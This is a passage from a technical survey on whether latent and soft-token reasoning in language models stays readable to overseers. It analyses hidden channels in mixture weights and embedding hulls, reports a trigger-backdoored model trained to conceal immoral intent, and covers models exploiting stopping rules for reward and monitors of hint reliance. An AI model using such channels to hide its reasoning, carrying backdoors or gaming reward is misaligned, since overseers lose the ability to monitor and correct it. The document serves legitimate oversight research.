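Across the three maths benchmarks, hard tokens did better in 12 of the 15 single-attempt comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one, by 0.7 points. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the safest reading is that removing the weights did no harm.

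When the models sampled hard tokens instead of always taking the top one, their accuracy on a single attempt was often lower than with noisy soft tokens. Random sampling explains this better than a code in the weights, because the gap was much larger before any soft training. For the Llama model in the first row, GSM8K accuracy was 45.0% with sampled hard tokens and 65.2% with noisy soft tokens before that training, and 70.5% and 74.1% after it.

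The swap is good evidence that these models didn't need the weights to reach their answers, but weaker evidence that they didn't use them. A model that receives hard tokens may reach the same answer in a different way, and information in the weights may also have been available from the text or through attention. Average accuracy would not show either possibility. It also would not show whether the weights carried information unrelated to the answer, which an overseer might care about just as much.

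Training may also have put little effective pressure on the weights. Zheng and colleagues make this criticism of Butt and colleagues' method. They argue that many different mixtures produce the same soft token, so when a noisy vector leads to a correct answer, it is unclear which probabilities training should reinforce. If they are right, the swap has been tried only on a method that shapes the weights poorly.

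Zheng and colleagues ran their soft-trained models only with soft tokens. They also ran the reverse swap, giving soft tokens to models trained on hard ones, and average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. This is weak evidence about leakage, because those models had no chance to learn a code. Tang and colleagues compared their models with a discrete model, but they trained it separately, so this comparison isn't a swap either.

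Two other comparisons suggest that the exact weights contribute little to the gains. Butt and colleagues trained "fuzzy" models at a temperature so low that each mixture is almost always a single token plus noise. These models did about as well as the soft ones, so the noise may account for more of the benefit than the mixing.

Tang and colleagues compared weighting the three tokens by probability with simply averaging them. The larger model scored 41.5% with weights and 41.3% without, and the smaller one scored 31.4% with weights and 31.5% without. With plain averaging, a list of the three tokens drawn completely describes the input to the next step, and there are no graded values that could carry hidden information. The model could still develop a private convention about which tokens appear together.

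### Signs of pressure on the weights

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning shapes the distributions behind soft tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model more certain of each token, so the model's soft tokens would carry less information if it were later run with them. Soft training has less of this effect. In the runs of Tang and colleagues, entropy fell by 9.4% with ordinary training and by 5.8% to 7.1% with soft training. In the larger DeepSeek model of Zheng and colleagues, entropy fell to nearly zero with ordinary training but held steady or rose with soft training. By the covariance formula, the soft-trained models can carry more information in the mixture weights.

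Some versions of soft reasoning use a rule, such as Cold Stop, that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row, so the weights also determine when reasoning stops. Tang and colleagues used rules of this kind during training but dropped them because the models learned to exploit them and produced incoherent text. They give no numbers, and the models weren't hiding anything about the question, but this is a direct observation of training distorting a model's confidence to increase reward when a stopping rule depended on that confidence.

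Zheng and colleagues describe a mixture that may be new. While solving a school maths problem, one of their trained models produced a soft token that combined "No" and "Yeah". Someone who read only the top token would have seen just one of those words. They didn't find this combination in the untrained model's output on 1,319 problems. They interpret it as two lines of reasoning kept alive at once, but it could also be two interchangeable ways to start a sentence. They didn't change the mixture's weights to test its effect.

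None of the three papers on reinforcement learning tested whether a soft-trained model passes on information that a reader of the top tokens would miss. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest studying Butt and colleagues' models in future work. A direct test would keep the top token at every step, change only how the remaining weight is distributed, and check whether the answer changes. The leakage formula for concept bottlenecks also applies here, with the top tokens as the hard values and the full mixtures as the soft ones. Butt and colleagues' models can already run on hard tokens with no loss in greedy accuracy, which removes the extra information in the mixtures and leaves an ordinary written chain of thought.

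## Latent-SFT: holding latent thoughts to the vocabulary space

Each mixture in Soft Thinking stands for about one word, so the mixtures shorten the reasoning only a little. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) train a model to pack several written tokens into each mixture. Their 2025 method, Latent-SFT, uses supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and requires every latent thought to be a combination of word embeddings. This requirement improves accuracy, and it might also seem to keep the thoughts readable, because they stay within the space of real words.

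### The gap between hidden states and embeddings

Coconut feeds hidden states back into the model in place of the usual word embeddings. The two kinds of vector have the same length, but a hidden state is used to predict the next word, while an embedding represents the most recent one.

Deng and colleagues compared hidden states with embeddings in a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. The two sets of vectors had different means and variances, and they formed separate clusters when plotted along their main directions of variation. The first layers received only embeddings during pretraining, so they were not trained to process hidden states. Deng and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain Coconut's weak results.

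*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Coconut's latent vectors lay far from the vocabulary both with and without fine-tuning.

### Training a latent to replace written steps

Latent-SFT has two training stages. The first turns each written solution into a chain of latents:

1. Compression: Deng and colleagues cut the solution into segments of fixed length, such as two or four tokens, and insert a placeholder after each one. An attention mask lets the placeholder draw only on the written text before it, so its hidden state hᵢ has to summarise the reasoning so far.
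2. Projection: the output layer converts hᵢ into weights αᵢ over the whole vocabulary, and the latent zᵢ is the average of the embeddings with those weights.
3. Decoding: given the question and the latents up to zᵢ, the model has to write the rest of the solution. A second mask hides the earlier written steps, so any information from them has to come through the latents.

The encoder that produces the latents and the model that decodes them train in turn, and then together. The projection uses the soft-token formula, but the pressure on the weights is much stronger. In concept-bottleneck terms, this stage is joint training with a concept-loss weight of zero. The decoding error flows back into the weights, and no term in the loss rewards a weight on "subtract" for meaning subtraction. The weights start out meaningful because the encoder starts as a copy of a language model. Deng and colleagues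 also freeze the embeddings, but training can still change how the other layers use them.

In the second stage, the model learns to produce the latents itself. It trains to match its next-token probabilities to the stored weights, alongside the usual loss on the answer. To keep it from memorising quirks of the encoder, Deng and colleagues perturb the target weights afresh at every training step:

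p̃ = softmax((log α + g) / τ)

Here g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ is 1. The loss is linear in these targets, so the model learns their average. For two tokens weighted 90% to 10%, the average is about 82% to 18%. The noise therefore makes the mixtures more even, which lets more information through, according to the covariance formula for soft tokens. The noise would hide small differences only if it were also present in the latents when the trained model reasons, but the formula adds it only to the training targets.

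### Accuracy, length and the hidden-state comparison

The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaged over four sets of school maths problems. Length is the number of tokens or latents in the reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 53.8% | 56.5 |
| Coconut | 27.6% | 6.0 |
| Latent-SFT, two tokens per latent | 55.8% | 10.3 |
| Same, with raw hidden states | 47.7% | 10.1 |
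| Latent-SFT, four tokens per latent | 52.4% | 5.6 |
| Same, with raw hidden states | 45.0% | 5.4 |

When each latent replaced two tokens, Latent-SFT beat written reasoning by two points with chains 5.5 times shorter. That replacement alone should only halve a chain, and Deng and colleagues describe one example as nearly 50% shorter than its reference solution. The rest of the difference is presumably because the comparison model writes longer solutions.

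The paper uses the DeepSeek model for harder problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% with written reasoning to 79.8% with chains 3.6 times shorter, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.7% to 19.2% with chains 2.7 times shorter. The AIME comparison favours short chains, because the written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, so many probably reached the limit before finishing.

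Raw hidden states did worse everywhere, reaching 67.8% on MATH-500 and 7.8% on AIME. But removing the projection presumably also removes the vocabulary weights that the second stage uses as training targets, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model benefits from receiving mixtures of embeddings or from learning to predict them.

*A*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compresses some reasoning steps into single latents and leaves the others as text. During training, the target for each latent is the average of the step's tokens, a soft distribution over the vocabulary. At inference, the model feeds back raw hidden states. Removing the soft targets lowered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 94.5% to 72.5%, while removing the averaged embeddings that stand in for each step during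 training lowered it only to 92.8%. So vocabulary targets can help a great deal even when the latents are not mixtures of words. The latents' hidden states also clustered separately from those of the text. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a person could read the compressed steps from them.

### How many paths a latent holds

Deng and colleagues argue that a latent holds several lines of reasoning at once. They first checked how much of the written solution a latent preserves by counting how many of the tokens it replaced appear among its most probable tokens. The average was above one for almost every problem, so the latents keep some connection to the written steps. But the lists ran to as many as 300 tokens, and school maths solutions consist mostly of numbers and operators, so some matches may be due to chance. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), which looks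 for whole solutions in Coconut-type latents, warns that if the list is too long, random solutions would turn up about as often as the real one.

To count paths, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to the test problems. Each solution m gets a score, which is the average over latents of log(weight on that solution's tokens + ε), where ε is a small constant and only the 100 most probable tokens count. A softmax turns the scores into shares Pₘ, and the effective number of paths is

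N_eff = exp(−Σₘ Pₘ log Pₘ)

The measure is 1 when one solution has the entire share and 4 when four solutions have equal shares. Deng and colleagues found an average of roughly three to four, and they treat any value above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning.

This measure overstates the evidence for parallel paths. It averages the evidence over steps instead of adding it up, so a solution that gets twice the weight of the only alternative at every step ends up with two-thirds of the share. N_eff is then 1.9, above the threshold, although the combined odds over ten steps would be about 1,000 to 1. Latents that contained no tokens from any solution would get the highest possible value, since all the scores would be equal. The alternative solutions also share many numbers, so the same weights can support several of them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite the claim about parallel paths but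 did not test it.

The latents' most probable tokens are hard to read. In one example, the written solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. The most probable tokens, joined together, are "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18". A reader who knows the solution can pick out the 9, the 2 and the 18, but not the subtraction. Deng and colleagues describe these tokens as unintelligible to humans, although they also describe the method as interpretable.

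Latents without this constraint are sometimes easier to read. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model whose latents are trained on a teacher model's internal vectors, with no token targets. In one problem, the second and fourth latents gave high probability to 80 and 160, the two intermediate results. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

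### What the span and the convex hull exclude

Deng and colleagues define a latent as any linear combination of word embeddings, z = Eα, where the columns of E are the embeddings. The smaller LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 2,048 dimensions. If 2,048 of those embeddings are linearly independent, every 2,048-dimensional vector is a linear combination of word embeddings, including the raw hidden states that the method is meant to exclude.

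A latent can stay in embedding space and still drift far from the embeddings of the relevant words. In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) start from a word embedding and repeatedly add a learned displacement, trained to imitate the jumps between words in written solutions. After ten steps in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the latents had an average cosine distance of 0.98 to 0.99 from the embeddings at matching points in the written solution, where 1 means perpendicular. The ten tokens nearest to a latent included one from the next stretch of that solution less than 0.3% of the time.

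These latents were still useful. With five or ten of them, the median correct answer to a school maths problem took under 200 steps, compared with about 1,000 when the same model used none. In early experiments, a token-level loss on the latents worsened performance, but Xu and colleagues found that softer targets helped.

The projection in Latent-SFT is stricter than the definition. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so z lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The hull is bounded, so it excludes vectors that are far from every word. But it has the full 2,048 dimensions unless all the embeddings lie in a single flat slice of the space. Because softmax gives every token some weight, the weights can shift slightly without any becoming negative, so z can move a small distance in any direction and stay inside the hull.

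So the hull can hold a complete copy of the hidden state. If c is a point in the interior, and hidden states have a maximum length, then

z = c + εh

lies in the hull for every hidden state h once ε is small enough. A later layer can recover h by subtracting c and dividing by ε. The projection comes close to doing this at high temperatures, where the weights are nearly equal and z changes almost linearly with h. At ordinary temperatures, it distorts the copy and compresses many directions severely, but that comes from the shape of the softmax, and staying inside the hull does not require it.

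Deng and colleagues also point to the low effective rank of embedding matrices, meaning the embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. The hull is therefore long in those few directions and thin in the others. Signals in the thin directions have to be small, so rounding or noise can hide them more easily, but they are still usable if later layers amplify them. Deleting the thin directions would impose a real limit, but the remaining directions would still carry graded values that a list of top tokens doesn't show.

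### Four words in two dimensions

Different weights on the tokens can produce the same vector. Suppose a model has only four tokens, with "add" at (1, 0), "subtract" at (−1, 0), "double" at (0, 1) and "halve" at (0, −1). Their convex hull is the diamond with these four corners.

| Mixture | Add | Subtract | Double | Halve | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | (0.2, 0) |
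| B | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | (0.2, 0) |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | (0.2, 0) |
| D | 40% | 20% | 25% | 15% | (0.2, 0.1) |

Mixture A looks like a choice between adding and subtracting, and mixture B looks mostly like a choice between doubling and halving, but both produce exactly the same vector for the next step. An overseer who recorded the weights would see a difference that isn't in the vector, and couldn't tell from the vector alone which mixture produced it. In the LLaMA model, the weights that produce a particular vector can vary in up to 126,207 independent ways.

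Mixtures C and D show the opposite problem. "Add" is the top token in both, with the same weight, but the vectors differ. For someone who reads only the top token, the move from C to D is in an off-vocabulary direction, even though both vectors are inside the hull. The same thing can happen with a real vocabulary and a longer list of tokens. If an overseer sees the top five tokens and they hold 80% of the weight, the other 20% can move among more than 128,000 unlisted tokens without changing the list, as long as none of them overtakes the fifth.

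Even very small moves can affect what a model eventually writes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, shifted the prompt embeddings of an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, both runs began with identical tokens while their hidden states differed. Eventually one token changed, and the texts quickly diverged. This shows only that the text is sensitive to small moves. To use them as a code, a model would also need to control their effects.

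### Limits that would narrow the channel

Limiting the number of active tokens would help most, because a mixture of k fixed tokens can move in at most k − 1 independent directions. It would also normally remove the ambiguity between mixtures A and B. Two different k-token mixtures can give the same vector only if one of the embeddings involved, of which there are at most 2k, is a weighted sum of the others, with weights that may be negative but add up to 1. Any four points in two dimensions meet this condition, but a few dozen embeddings in 2,048 dimensions normally don't. Near-duplicate embeddings could still make two mixtures hard to tell apart.

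Coarse weights would limit the graded values that remain. If each latent mixed three tokens with weights in steps of 10%, it could carry at most about 53 bits, and an overseer could see all of them as three words and three round numbers. Noise in the latents would hide differences smaller than the rounding, if it stayed on after training. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic already hides very small differences in a similar way, and Jaca and colleagues found that it hid their smallest perturbations.

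The soft-token experiments included versions of all three limits, but none tested whether the limits made the reasoning more readable. Deng and colleagues don't report results for shortened or rounded mixtures. The limits may hurt performance more in Latent-SFT, where each latent has to replace several tokens and carry enough information to finish the solution.

A direct test would be to rebuild each latent from only the tokens and rounded weights shown to an overseer, and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy held up, the overseer's record would contain everything the model needed from the latents to reach its answers. The record might still be unreadable, like "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18", because a model can use a short list of ordinary tokens to mean something the overseer doesn't know.

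## Coconut and CODI: reading latent thoughts after the fact

Latent-SFT builds its latents out of word embeddings, but Coconut and a related method, CODI, have no such constraint. Each reasoning step passes a whole hidden state to the next, and we have to decode that vector afterwards with a readout to learn what it contains. These models show how readable latent reasoning is when the design does nothing to keep it readable, and on school arithmetic it is more readable than one might expect.

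### Learning latent steps from written ones

Both methods use a special token to start the reasoning, run a fixed number of latent steps (usually six), and use another token to switch back to ordinary text for the answer. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small trained network before feeding it back into the model.

A Coconut model first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps with latents in stages, until no written steps remain. At each stage, the model learns to predict any remaining steps and the answer.

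CODI trains one model to solve each problem in two ways. As a "teacher", it writes out the reasoning and the answer. As a "student", it reasons in latents and writes only the answer. The loss is

L = L_teacher + L_student + δ · |h_student − h_teacher|

where the last term compares the hidden states just before the answer and δ is its weight. This term pulls the student towards the state that written reasoning would have produced, but doesn't specify what any single latent should contain.

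### Latents that the answer does not need

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with both Coconut and CODI. They used arithmetic problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a terpus".

Before decoding anything, they tested whether the models' answers depended on the latents. They ended the reasoning after zero to five latents and recorded when the answer stopped changing. They also replaced each latent with the average latent for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem.

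| Model | Share of latents needed, logic | Share of latents needed, arithmetic | Arithmetic accuracy with average latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 0.0–0.1% | 69.0% | down 26.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 0.5–4.0% | 53.6% | down 31.5 points |
| Coconut, Llama | 0.0% | 22.5% | down 5.8 points |
| CODI, Llama | 0.7% | 37.7% | down 25.0 points |

On the logic puzzles, the latents were almost never necessary, and averaging them changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps on the same puzzles.

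The advantage of latent models on logic therefore seems to come from their training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by training models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. On logic, the accuracy of direct answers was within 0.4 points of that of answers after latent reasoning. On arithmetic, latent reasoning improved accuracy over direct answering by at most 5.9 points, and in one model reduced it by 2.4 points. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* similarly reports that Coconut reached 96.6% accuracy without any latents by getting the answer directly from the question.

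In a logic puzzle, Coconut's first latent spread probability over several candidate categories. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top candidate was already the model's final answer, which undermines the Coconut developers' suggestion that the model was searching several paths at once. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) introduces a control model to catch such mistakes. The control keeps Coconut's format and training stages but doesn't feed latents back, so any pattern that also appears in it can't be evidence of latent reasoning.

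### Finding correct solutions in the latents

The latents mattered only for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for correct solutions in the latents from arithmetic problems. They used vocabulary projection to list the ten most probable tokens for each latent, then worked backwards from the answer. For each step in a known solution, they checked whether the numbers it used appeared earlier. They ignored the operators because symbols such as "+" rarely appeared.

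In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut GPT-2 model, 30 was the top token for one latent and 40 was the top token for a later one. The numbers multiplied to get each result were in the list just before it.

When the search could also take numbers from the question, it found a correct solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut GPT-2 answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% for the other three models. When every number had to come from the latents, the figure was 65% for Coconut GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others. The latents of those three models mostly show intermediate results, and the reader has to work out how the model got them.

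A two-step problem therefore often requires finding just one intermediate number. For Coconut GPT-2, the search succeeded on 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which studied CODI on a different arithmetic task, likewise found the intermediate results in short chains but not the middle ones in longer chains.

To check for chance matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the method, because a solution to another problem also starts from numbers that the question being tested seldom contains. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) used a stricter test that required the intermediate results to appear in the right order. They did so for 39% of questions with CODI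 and 19% with Coconut, compared with at most 0.3% for random values. The latent thoughts therefore do contain intermediate results, though less often than the highest figures suggest.

A ten-token list covers much more of a latent in some models than in others. In three of the four models, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. In the CODI Llama model, it takes about 5,000 tokens to reach that share, so a short list leaves out much of the model's state. This model was also the most accurate of the four on arithmetic, at 56.0%. Even in the other three, latents with the same top tokens can differ in ways the list doesn't show, as with Latent-SFT's mixtures.

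### Checking a decoded step by changing the question

An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that proposes steps and tests them. It takes the most probable whole number in a latent as the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced it from the question and earlier results.

For example, one problem involves 22 medals, a friend with 5 fewer, and the number 10. One latent shows 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. If the question says 6 fewer instead, the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. The method makes three such edits and checks whether the number in the latent changes as predicted. Here, 22 − 5 passed all three checks, and the other calculation passed only one.

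For Coconut GPT-2, the method found a complete solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of its three checks. The figure fell to 84% with two checks and 67% with all three. It was up to 62 points lower when the model's answer was wrong, so failure to find a verified solution could be a sign of a wrong answer. Coconut's figures were up to 49 points lower with Llama than with GPT-2. The tests used only 460 problems, selected so that every number was a single token and none appeared twice.

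A decoded number that changes correctly with the question is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the model could compute that number, store it in the latent and then get its answer some other way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this and don't claim that the model uses the solutions they decode. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the latent itself.

### Changing the latents

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that CODI uses numbers people can decode. The experiments tested a Llama model on 1,000 problems, each with two intermediate results. Vocabulary projection showed one result in the third latent and the other in the fifth.

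They then replaced these latents with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate result, and fell if they had a different one. Replacing the fifth latent also made the model give the answer implied by the new number more often than replacing it with a random vector did, though not very often.

In another experiment, the researchers averaged the model's internal representation of the question over many versions of it with different numbers, which left the model almost unable to answer. Putting the original latents back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Latents from unrelated problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so most of the useful information in the latents was the intermediate results, which a reader could identify.

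The swap test in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* gives a more mixed result. It takes two problems that differ by one edit and runs the model on one with the latents from the other. The projection of Coconut's latents showed the other problem's intermediate values in 45% of pairs, but the answer followed the swapped latents in only 9%, so the readable content often had no effect on the answer. For CODI, the projection showed the values in 25% of pairs and the answer followed in 40%, so in at least 15% of pairs the answer followed the swapped latents even though the projection didn't show the new values.

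Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied latent reasoning in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that a simple linear map could convert latents into good approximations of the hidden states the model has when it writes out the same steps. They also tried several interventions:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latents | 10.7% |
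| Keep only the first latent | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early latent towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early latent in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Transplant all latents from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that latents hold robust reasoning that can transfer between problems, and that the early ones are critical. Their results support a weaker claim. Removing every latent left nearly 90% of answers unchanged. The targeted edits had larger effects, but they show that the model is sensitive to carefully chosen vectors, not that it normally relies on its latents. They also emphasise that transplanted latents moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. That is still under half, and very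 few answers changed.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which removing or disturbing latents left most predictions unchanged. The results of Cywinski and colleagues are a credible exception, but they come from one small model and problems with a fixed structure.

### Training a decoder to describe each step

Vocabulary projection gives a list of tokens, and a trained decoder can turn a latent into a sentence or an equation. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add such a decoder to Coconut or CODI. During training, the decoder receives the k-th latent, z_k, and has to write the k-th step of the solution, s_k. The total loss is

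L = λ_step · Σₖ [−log p(s_k | z_k)] + λ_answer · L_answer

Training backpropagates the decoding error into the latents, so it changes the model's reasoning as well as the decoder. The model can answer questions without the decoder, so users can discard it or keep it to read the latents.

With GPT-2, adding the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that wrote out its reasoning. Wei and colleagues also found that ordinary Coconut training can collapse when it uses more latents. In one run with five latents, accuracy fell to 12.5%, and the latents became nearly identical and lost almost all information about operators. At least for these small models, training latents to be describable can also make them more useful.

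*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao et al., 2026) presents Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning, a method that uses the same model to reason in latents and to decode them. The model first answers a question using latents. It then receives only those latents and an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain. Because it doesn't have the question during decoding, its information about the problem has to come from the latents. The method reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written reasoning.

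Neither training objective requires the answer to depend on what the decoder describes. A latent could store a textbook solution in some of its directions and the information that determines the answer in others. The decoder would write a correct solution, the model would give a correct answer, and both losses would be low. Using the same weights for decoding and answering doesn't rule this out.

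Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness on image questions by having GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agreed with the model's answer. The score was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, and they took the gap as a sign that the text reflects real reasoning. But a decoder that always wrote the textbook solution would produce a similar gap, since that solution agrees only with right answers. A faithful description of a wrong answer should show how the model went wrong, so it should also score high.

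*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* applied its swap test to a model that has a trained decoder. In about 40% of pairs, the decoded text showed a value from the other problem, but the model's answer didn't match that problem's answer. Most of these cases aren't evidence against the decoder, because the reasoning went wrong after that value. Natural language autoencoders instead train descriptions by checking whether the text is enough to reconstruct the vector.

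### Monitoring latents without reading them

An overseer who wants to detect only one kind of behaviour may not need a description of the latents, because a probe trained on them might be enough. Ramjee (2026) tested this in *Ulterior Motives* on a GPT-2 Coconut model trained to hide bad intentions. The training data came from 12,000 social situations, with moral and immoral reasoning written by GPT-4o.

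Ramjee trained the model with two trigger tokens, T and O. With T alone, the training examples had immoral reasoning followed by a moral action. With both triggers, the reasoning and the action were both immoral. O alone changed nothing. The trained model behaved as intended, choosing moral actions 91.7% of the time with T alone and 12.4% with both triggers.

Ramjee trained the probes to tell "T and O" from "O alone", then tested them on "T alone" versus no trigger, two conditions in which the model's actions were nearly the same. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first latent to 58.3% at the sixth (chance is 50%). Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it.

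A simpler explanation is that the probe may just detect traces of the trigger token, since T is present on only one side of both comparisons. These traces would be strongest in the first latent, which comes right after the question, and fade later. Testing a third trigger that doesn't affect the reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment does show that latents can carry information about a hidden state that the model's actions don't reveal.

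In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared latent and written reasoning directly. They added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to questions and tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint had changed the model's answer. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama models to rely on hints, because the original CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on arithmetic when given the correct answer.

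The table gives the average AUC of monitors trained for this purpose. In each cell, the first figure is for the dataset used in training and the second is for a different dataset of the same type.

| Model and what the monitor receives | Arithmetic | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, activations at the answer | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
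| CODI, answer only | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
| CODI, vocabulary projection of latents | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| CODI, activations at the answer | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, decoded latents | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT, activations at the answer | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

On arithmetic problems, projecting the latents into words made CODI almost as easy to monitor as written reasoning. Written reasoning helped reveal copied hints there because the model's answer disagreed with its last calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the others. Such contradictions were less common on everyday questions, where the model could write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested.

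On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder turned every latent into some version of "People ...", even though it was trained to write out each reasoning step. A monitor that saw only the answer did about as well as one that also saw the decoder's output.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal activations matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results support this, but most of the best monitors used activations at the answer, so they are weaker evidence on whether the latents themselves are readable. The monitors also learned from labelled examples of the behaviour they had to find, which an overseer looking for something unexpected wouldn't have.

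### Whether latents could be easier to read than text

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent reasoning models are more interpretable than people had assumed. A bolder argument is that such models could become easier to oversee than models that reason in text. An ordinary model uses the same weights for its reasoning and its answers, so training it to phrase answers a certain way can also change how it writes its reasoning. Latents look very different from output text, so such training might affect them less. If one latent holds a whole thought, decoding it might also be easier than working out how several oddly used words affect one another.

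The arithmetic results partly support this argument, since a single latent often holds the result of a whole step. But a latent can also mix several ideas, and the argument depends on someone being able to build a decoder that separates them. The decoders tested so far worked best when the important content was a number that fits in one token.

The latents in these models were also unusually likely to stay readable. Coconut learned by replacing written steps with latents, CODI by matching the results of written reasoning, and SIM-CoT by reproducing each written step. For arithmetic, the written solutions contained only equations, so the latents would naturally store the same numbers that people look for. Gradients from the answer loss did pass through the latents, but an unreadable code would have helped little because the models were small, the problems were short, and the latents were often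 not needed.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may arise only because the models were trained on written solutions. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to learn from, may develop more alien representations that are harder to decode with vocabulary projection. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether reliance on hints could still be detected in the latents after such training, and note that training against a monitor can teach a model to disguise even its written reasoning.

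## Discrete reasoning steps: learned codes and written text

The latents in Coconut and CODI can differ in ways that a list of tokens or a decoded sentence doesn't show. Discrete reasoning steps are meant to prevent this. At each step, the model picks one item from a fixed list of learned codes or ordinary words and passes on only that item, much as a hard concept bottleneck passes on only a yes or a no. However, later steps can still reach earlier internal vectors through attention. With either codes or words, a reader has to know how the model uses each item, and training can change that.

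### Turning text into codes

Vector quantization converts a passage of text into a code in three steps:

1. An encoder network reads the passage and produces a vector h.
2. A codebook holds K vectors, c₁ to c_K. The vector closest to h, called c_a, replaces it, and its position a in the list is the code.
3. A decoder network receives c_a and tries to write out the original passage.

The usual loss is

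L = −log p(text | c_a) + ‖sg[h] − c_a‖² + β ‖h − sg[c_a]‖²

where sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the code. Picking the nearest code would normally block the error signal, so training uses a straight-through estimator to pass the decoder's error back to h.

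Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, used this method to shorten written solutions, with one code for every 16 text tokens. They added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and fine-tuned it on solutions that begin with codes and continue in ordinary text. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), which replaces the whole written solution with codes. DLR renders the solution as an image, encodes it, and quantizes the resulting vectors. It uses images because encoders built to read scanned documents can represent a page of text with few vectors.

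A code is one of K possibilities, so it can carry at most log₂ K bits.

| Method and task | Codes in the codebook | Limit per code |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, logic puzzles | 64 | 6 bits |
| Su and colleagues, mazes | 512 | 9 bits |
| Su and colleagues, mathematics | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| DLR, mathematics | 10,000 | about 13.3 bits |

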